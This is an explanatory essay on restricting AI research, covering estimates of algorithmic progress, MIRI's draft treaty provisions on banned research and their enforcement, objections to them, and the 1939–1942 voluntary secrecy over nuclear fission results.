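# Suppressing AI research knowledge: secrecy, publication bans and restricted mathematics

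## Why a ban on AI hardware might have to reach research as well

Restrictions on AI research are voluntary or legal limits on discovering, publishing or teaching methods for building more capable AI systems. Most proposals to halt advanced AI start with hardware instead, because governments can find and count it. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips. A government that controls the chips can enforce a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic steps, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that developers may use to train a model.

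Developers make AI systems more capable by using more computation and by finding better methods, such as a better network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data. A common simplification treats capability as a function of A × T, where T is the computation used for training and A is the efficiency of the methods. Algorithmic progress is growth in A. If A triples, one chip can do what used to take three, so capability can still rise even if a hardware ban caps T.

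*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring above 10²² FLOP, and ban some research. Scher and colleagues call the research ban controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that the treaty would fail without it.

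### A threefold fall each year

The drafters take their figure for the speed of algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and adds a term for the calendar year to capture improvement that size and data do not explain. On the paper's preferred fit, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which the drafters round to a threefold fall each year.

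Progress also came in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. But Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the performance gains to increased computation, so a hardware cap would remove the larger source of gains.

If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year under a ban, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴/3ⁿ after n years. It would reach the 10²² line after about 4.2 years, when 3ⁿ = 100, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. At the ends of the confidence interval, this would take two and a half years or nearly eight.

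The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training uses 40% of that, sixteen chips need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after five years the same capability takes 10²⁴/243, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the same chips finish in about a week.

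Regulators could respond by cutting the chip limit to a third of its level each year. The limit would then fall from sixteen chips to one in two and a half years. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would cover ordinary computers a year or two later. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try.

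### Newer estimates

Several later estimates are close to threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, though a key input came from only two model families. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates 3.22-fold from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

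Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho, the lead author of the threefold estimate, gives a best guess of tenfold in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho now counts post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold by direct observation, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

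The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, an author of the draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from December 2025, Scher took successive levels on a benchmark index and tracked over time the smallest amount of training computation that had reached each one. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. A commenter objected that a method whose results range from about 1 to the tens of thousands is not reliable. When asked for a forecast, the commenter predicted roughly a 13-fold fall over the next year for one recent capability level. Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an interval from 2 to 200.

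| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | Years for 10²⁴ FLOP to shrink to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 6.6 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.2 |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 2.6 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 |
| 16× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | 1.7 |
| 60× | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, weighted average | 1.1 |

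The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers have an advantage because they know the capability is possible and can train a small model on a large one's output, which is called distillation. Developers at the frontier, working towards capabilities that no model has yet, have nothing to copy, and nobody measures their rate of progress well. That frontier rate matters most for a ban meant to keep superintelligence from ever existing, while the catch-up rate matters more for keeping an existing dangerous capability out of more hands.

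### Would a hardware limit slow the research by itself?

All these rates come from years in which developers were also buying far more computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the two trends are hard to separate. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra computation it needed. Most changes were worth less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the step from the LSTM (the older design that the transformer replaced), came to a factor of 7.9, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for roughly a decade.

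They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of computation, the total gain from all the improvements they considered was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

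If that is right, much of what looks like a stream of discoveries is a few discoveries whose benefits grow with the computation used. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits would also hide good ideas, since a method that does especially well only in large runs looks ordinary in small ones. The worked example above then looks too pessimistic, because it assumes that savings made at 10²⁴ FLOP carry over to runs hundreds of times smaller. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning about very small models. If the computation needed fell 2.1-fold a year, it would take 6.2 years to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP.

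The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains a good part of recent progress. The 3,360-fold gain applies to runs of about 10²² FLOP, which the draft treaty would still allow, so a cap at that level would let developers keep all of it. The cap could block only later gains that need bigger runs.

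*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation each original paper used. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is about 1/250 of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount of computation, though some of those needed many chips at once. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations.

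Barnett, who works at MIRI, counted only the experiments that the papers reported, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at full scale and everything that closed companies kept to themselves. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would economise and look for methods that suit small machines. Among innovations that need non-trivial computation, requirements are rising by about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend holds, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, the level at which the draft treaty prohibits training. A hardware cap may therefore restrict future research more than it would have restricted past research.

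A ban that stopped only training, however, would let existing AI systems continue doing research. The draft treaty allows existing models to keep running, and these now do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research computation going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. They calculate that AI's contribution is still too weak to make progress accelerate on its own, and that a shortage of chips for experiments could hold it back.

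A hardware limit would probably slow the search for better methods but not stop it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches much the same view, while noting that attempts to monitor algorithmic research face serious political and practical obstacles. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely need some restrictions on research. That timeline fits the high estimates of algorithmic progress better than the low ones. At two- or threefold a year, a hardware ban has several years before its thresholds fail. Barnett also argues that algorithmic progress, whether fast or slow, is almost impossible to reverse. A government that has lost track of some chips, by contrast, can still look for them.

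### Joy's case for relinquishment

The idea of protecting the public by leaving certain things undiscovered is older than the present dispute. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made a well-known case for it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, which governments could guard, but that the new technologies would require mainly knowledge and some of their products could copy themselves. Joy therefore thought the only realistic course was to limit the pursuit of that knowledge. He called this relinquishment, cited the US renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

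Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, soon replied that giving up whole fields would drive them underground, where the least scrupulous people would carry on. He also argued that enforcement would take something close to a totalitarian state. He did accept narrow prohibitions, for instance on nanomachines that could replicate in the wild.

AI is currently between Joy's two cases, technologies that need rare materials and technologies that need only knowledge. Its rare material is chips, so an underground laboratory would still have to hide a cluster. Each threefold fall in the computation needed moves AI closer to needing only knowledge.

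### Four degrees of restriction

The mildest way to restrict research is voluntary silence, where scientists or companies keep results to themselves, alone or by agreement, without any law compelling them. This slows down everyone who would have read the results, but not the people who already have them, and a single outsider who publishes can undo it.

Limits on publication put an authority in charge of who may read the work, while the work itself goes on. Most of the legal vocabulary belongs here, and much of it is American:

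- Prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, as opposed to punishment afterwards.
- Prepublication review is a procedure in which authors submit work to an authority before publishing it.
- A secrecy order, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, forbids an inventor to disclose what a patent application contains.
- Information is born secret if the law classifies it from the moment anyone creates it, without an official decision and even if the government had no part in the work.
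- Restricted Data is the legal category, dating from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for nuclear information that is born secret.

Limits on teaching go further than limits on publishing, covering lectures, supervision and conversation between colleagues. They matter because researchers also depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and do not fully write down. US law already covers some teaching because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. For AI, the group concerned is fairly small. Scher and colleagues, who want to stop some AI research, think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it.

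A ban on inquiry forbids research even if the results are never shared. Of the four degrees of suppression, only this one directly targets the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model. Silence, censorship and closed classrooms keep a method from spreading, but a company or state that finds one in private can still use it to train a stronger model. A ban on inquiry is also the hardest of the four to write. Its drafters have to separate capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper to build, from alignment research, which is meant to make them pursue the ends their developers or users intend. This is difficult because much of the field's research is dual-use, meaning that its results serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

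## The 2025 draft treaty that would ban some AI research

MIRI has published two main versions of its draft treaty. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The later one is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. In both, Article VIII restricts research and Article IX sets out how countries would check compliance.

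### What counts as Restricted Research

In the book's version, *Article VIII* restricts five kinds of research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable models of the day), if they raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- decentralised training methods, and methods suited to widely available or consumer hardware
- research into AI paradigms other than machine learning
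- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The definition of "methods" includes network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating training data. It leaves out anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts.

Restricted Research includes work that produces little or no improvement, such as a change that saves 1% of the cost of training or work on a different paradigm that leads nowhere. The draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, so the third item could cover old-fashioned rule-based planning software. In their notes to the later version, Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad and should not apply to spellcheckers.

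An international Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would sort Restricted Research into two categories. Countries would have to monitor Controlled Research and prevent Banned Research. Neither version of the draft assigns any topic to either category. The division could also change the boundaries between the two categories and between Restricted Research and all other research.

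In both versions, the Director-General of the treaty's technical body can change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. In the book's version, the council has fifteen members, who vote by simple majority if they cannot agree within 24 hours. In the November version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto. If they disagree, the change lapses, so a project could be restricted for a month and then become legal again.

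The draft also forbids countries from assisting or spreading Banned Research, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying chips for it. Read literally, this clause binds governments, but Scher and colleagues intend it to cover private work too. They want each country to be responsible for its part of a project that spans several countries, such as when a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third. They suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

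Article IX requires countries to penalise people who conduct Restricted Research. That category includes Controlled Research, which Article VIII allows, so the wording needs correcting before countries could turn it into criminal law.

### The case for restricting research

The drafters' first reason is that training a model takes steadily less computation. Their second is that a sudden advance, like the transformer, could undermine the treaty with little warning. The third is that a different paradigm might need so little hardware that limits on chips would not stop it. They think much better methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

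Scher and colleagues are reluctant to restrict research. They call their argument mainly descriptive, since preventing superintelligence means stopping the research aimed at it, whether or not anyone likes that. This is a reasonable argument that a research ban is necessary if one accepts the goal, but it gives no reason to think that countries could enforce the ban.

### What the November version changes

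| | Book's version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | A significant gain towards superintelligence, or a dramatic cut in the computation needed |
| Other AI paradigms | All | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Decentralised training | All, plus methods for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that aim to evade the compute thresholds |
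| AI chip design and manufacture | Restricted | Restricted |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in Article VIII | Exempt if they do not advance general capabilities |
| Training above 10²² FLOP | International staff can review the code | Only techniques on an approved list |

The narrower wording would leave far more computer science unrestricted. Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, though they expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within it. But the draft doesn't quantify "significantly" or "dramatically", and small improvements compound. Five methods that each cut the computation needed by a fifth would together cut it to about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). By the drafters' estimate, that is a full year of progress, though none of the five methods looks dramatic on its own. The book's harsher version does not have this gap.

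The change to other paradigms has a similar drawback. Someone who studies rule-based systems or maps the wiring of brains could carry on without permission, unless the work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Officials would have to judge this early, but the best evidence about an approach comes from pursuing it.

The exemption for applications protects much of what the public gets from AI research. It also gives researchers a reason to describe general work as applied, and sometimes they will do so sincerely. The transformer, for instance, began as a method for machine translation.

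The approved list makes up for some of this. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present at any training run above 10²² FLOP, check that the code uses only listed techniques, and approve the run in writing. Checking whether a method is on the list is much easier than deciding whether a new method is dangerous. But a university in any other member country would need both governments' consent to train a medium-sized model, although the technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine. Nobody would check the code for runs below 10²² FLOP, and researchers can discover a good deal at that scale.

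### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

The enforcement plan depends on the number of capable researchers being small. The drafters estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands, based on counts of several groups. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models, got 2,708, and rounded up to about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and up to tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

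Their lowest figure comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab. He put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model at "sub-150". He was counting people who could lead a very expensive training run, which the compute threshold would prevent anyway. A research ban also has to cover people who can find a better method, some of whom may never have managed a large run.

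### How inspectors would check

Under Article IX in the book's version, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them where the limits are. International inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted work, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. The November version drops the monitoring of whereabouts, which was the most intrusive measure, though inspectors might then take longer to notice that several well-known researchers had moved to the same remote town. It also has the United States and China conduct the interviews, and lets the researcher's own government oversee them.

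Both versions provide for accidental discoveries. A researcher who came across a prohibited method during legal work would report it through a secure channel, and the agency would contain it and inform the Research Controls division. Over the years, that division would collect the world's most useful prohibited ideas, making it an obvious target for spies.

Article X protects whistleblowers. Countries must offer them and their families asylum, and a confidentiality agreement cannot stop them from reporting a violation.

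In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described banning AI research as "only a little crazy", because governments already ban some research in other fields. Scher was less sure about verification and called the list of verification measures a "kitchen sink approach". Ten months later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogued 28 possible measures, from polygraphs and sting operations to automated review of a company's code. The catalogue leaves aside which research to prohibit, although some measures depend heavily on the answer. For example, an automated reviewer needs a definition of prohibited research to check the code against.

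Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. US financial regulators offer a model for rewarding whistleblowers. They pay them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors who review the code of permitted training runs could also catch a secret project indirectly. Suppose a group invents a better training method on a small hidden cluster. The group needs many more chips to train a powerful model with it, and nearly all large clusters are monitored. If the group submits a run that uses the new method, inspectors see an unfamiliar technique and know that somebody has been doing prohibited research. The group can avoid this only by training the powerful model on hidden chips too.

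Scher acknowledges that hidden data centres are the treaty's main weakness. Much of the research needs only a small cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100 chips. A hidden cluster could keep producing ideas for years, even if its owners could not apply those ideas at full scale.

Criminalising the research might slow it more than inspections would. Scher's openly speculative guess is that it would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because companies and investors mostly avoid illegal work. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the time needed to cut a capability's compute requirement from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would rise from 4.2 years to 42 years at 10% effort and 420 years at 1%. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas and could use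 AI to help them.

AI systems that can help with research could undermine the whole plan. Scher and colleagues wrote that the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by doing research themselves. By July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter claiming that these companies were close to fully automating AI research. Once software can do the work of human experts, the number of experts is a poor measure of a country's research capacity, and anyone can copy software.

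Scher proposes monitoring what AI systems are doing on known chips, or letting those chips run only approved models. Neither measure works on hidden chips, and someone would need to hide far fewer chips to run a model than to train one. But monitoring software raises fewer moral and legal objections than following people.

### Objections and replies

The online post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* (IABIED is the book's initials) raises three objections. A ban might stop every developer except a secret one, which would then win. Companies expecting a ban might race harder before it took effect. And a publication ban might hold back safety research, much of which overlaps with capabilities research.

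One commenter replied that secret projects would be less likely under a ban than they are now, when few controls exist. The commenter agreed, however, that a badly designed ban could raise the chance of a secret project winning, and also thought that a reckless race would do less harm now than later, when systems will be more powerful. Safety researchers could work under classification, as weapons scientists do at Los Alamos, the US nuclear laboratory.

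The post's author and the commenter disagreed mainly about how hard superintelligence is to build. The author thinks it is relatively easy, so a small group could build it in hiding. The commenter expects it to take large resources, or research that itself takes large resources. A ban looks much better if the commenter is right, and evidence about how much computation new methods need would help show which view is correct.

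Others worry about state power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers and the central control of chips, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, because the rest would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they do not expect to happen. In the 2026 catalogue, Scher also lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks, and singles out whistleblowing as a measure that is hard to abuse.

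American law is a more immediate obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which US courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for a paper on making training 20% cheaper, since the harm would come only after many further steps by other people. Mark and Scher still regard classification as sound policy, and MIRI presents their analysis as a starting point for further work.

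Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, writes in *Book Review* (2025) that people usually decline to take drastic action against speculative dangers, and are often right. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. He still thinks AI deserves more concern than most such dangers, partly because nobody could correct the mistake of building a hostile superintelligence.

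### Other proposals

Few other plans go as far as MIRI's on research. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to pause the most powerful systems, has suggested limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the advocacy group ControlAI, would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, a restriction more on how research is done than on what it studies. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, relies mainly on computation limits and legal liability.

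The July 2026 letter from company employees is milder still. Its signatories want the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (research done by machines) through international coordination, so that slowing it down becomes an option. IFP supports some preparation, partly because it fears that a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans.

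### If the ban never ended

Scher and colleagues want MIRI's proposed halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of successes in alignment research, broad agreement that the field's methods work, controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Members would review the treaty every three years, and any of them could leave with twelve months' notice.

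A temporary ban can work despite some leaks, provided that alignment research gets far enough before they add up. Under a permanent ban, the risk keeps growing for as long as the ban lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 2% chance that someone secretly finds a method good enough to defeat the hardware limits. The chance of at least one such discovery is then about 45% over thirty years and 87% over a century.

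Enforcement would get easier in one way as today's experts retired and took much of their tacit knowledge with them. But their published papers would remain, and new mathematicians and programmers could learn from them. Inspectors would start with a few thousand people they could name, but would eventually have to look for talented people they didn't know about. The ban on better AI chips would also have to continue, since better chips would let a hidden laboratory do more with less electricity.

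Researchers might also respond differently to a temporary ban than to a permanent one, which would require them to give up the subject. They may accept having to wait if they can see what would end the ban. A permanent ban would also leave governments with no date or condition after which they could stop monitoring. Even under a temporary ban, Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

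## Physicists' agreement to withhold fission results, 1939–1942

In 1940, American physicists stopped publishing sensitive work on nuclear fission, although no law required it. A first attempt a year earlier had failed. MIRI's proposal, by contrast, would have governments enforce its restrictions on research.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split (a fission) also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that sustained itself or grew. A controlled chain reaction could power a reactor, and an uncontrolled one might make a bomb. In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released neutrons, or how many.

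### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about chain reactions in 1933. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought, correctly, that the versions of the chain reaction he was then considering would not work, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

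In January 1939, at Columbia University in New York, Szilard tried again to persuade physicists to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by preparing for the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group he believed was also working on fission. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that nobody publish if fission released neutrons. The letter itself was much more tentative. He wrote that he might send a cable in some weeks, that his colleagues had reached no definite conclusions, and that he would welcome Joliot-Curie's opinion. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March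 Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

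When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was crucial to whether a chain reaction was possible. He also expected Joliot-Curie to eventually agree to withhold results, because the Columbia group could read the French results without revealing its own.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Joliot-Curie's colleague Hans Halban, cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that also worked on fission. Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, though he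 doubted anyone could hide important results from military experts.

### The French refusal

The French cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned of an American news service's February report that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. But those neutrons came from the radioactive fragments, seconds after fission, and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained that the Washington result was harmless, but Joliot-Curie replied that he had studied the question and wanted to publish.

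Weart's interviews and documents point to several other reasons. Joliot-Curie had little sympathy with secrecy. His group expected somebody to break the agreement, and feared that coming second would cost them money for research on nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan, which the French would have found more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, because they imagined one made from tons of natural uranium.

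In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. The objection was fair because Szilard's plan left out Germany and the Soviet Union. But Joliot-Curie's own laboratory was the main one missing among those Szilard wanted to include. The French assumed that physicists everywhere were doing the same experiment, but Weart found that only Columbia was.

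George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the dispute at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. According to Weart, the French paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

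One group's refusal therefore ended an agreement that most of the others were ready to join. It is less clear how long French cooperation would have kept Germany ignorant. According to Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), one of the German warnings that April relayed the contents of a lecture by the Göttingen physicist Wilhelm Hanle about getting energy from a pile of uranium and graphite. German physicists were already considering similar ideas and could have measured the neutrons themselves.

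### How Breit's committee worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up publications before they had established their reputations. The committee did nothing, and at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

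Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard's reply implied that an official scheme for withholding papers was under way. No such scheme existed yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

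In June the same journal published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two Berkeley physicists, reporting the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with fission. Authors can only hold back results that they recognise as dangerous, so a voluntary scheme needs somebody else to check their results.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then proposed such a check at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes the procedure:

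1. An author submitted a paper to a journal as usual.
2. If the editor doubted whether to print it, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the parent committee.
3. Breit usually circulated it to the other five members of his uranium subcommittee, who included Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner.
4. Breit told the editor what they had decided.

The subcommittee allowed harmless papers to be published and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Its members were physicists and chemists whom Breit trusted, and they had no official clearance. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), an interview for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also recalled leaving Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

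To protect authors' priority, Breit told editors that he expected the papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The *Physical Review* kept to this. It received the first report of plutonium, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), on 28 January 1941 and printed it in 1946 with the original date and a note that it was "voluntarily withheld". Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the five-year delay does not seem to have reduced their credit much.

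APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters about the release. John Tate, the journal's editor, had a list of 18 withheld items and worried about public criticism. He consulted Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would take advice. Within months, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear information under government control.

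Smyth judged the scheme "very successful in preventing publication". It was still nominally running in June 1945, but it had long been almost inactive because most physicists had joined war projects and stopped submitting papers. It is therefore weak evidence of whether scientists in peacetime would censor themselves for years.

### Why physicists agreed in 1940

The fall of France changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Physicists abroad were also publishing little about fission, so an American who delayed publication was less likely to lose credit for a discovery to a foreign rival. Breit could write as chairman of a national subcommittee, an advantage Szilard had lacked in 1939.

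The agreement was also easier to keep because few laboratories had the equipment for fission research and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. In AI, by contrast, Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies alone, and researchers can post a paper online without asking an editor. AI researchers also disagree about how dangerous their work is, whereas most of the physicists feared a German bomb.

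The physicists also gave up less than they would have under a research ban. They could continue their experiments, read some of each other's withheld papers and work on the American bomb. They withheld results to keep Germany behind while their own side went ahead. A lasting ban on AI research would require everyone to stop, including the people keeping the secrets.

### Did the withheld graphite measurement matter?

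A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, but absorbs very few of them itself. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but Pegram eventually took Szilard's side.

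The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart therefore thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

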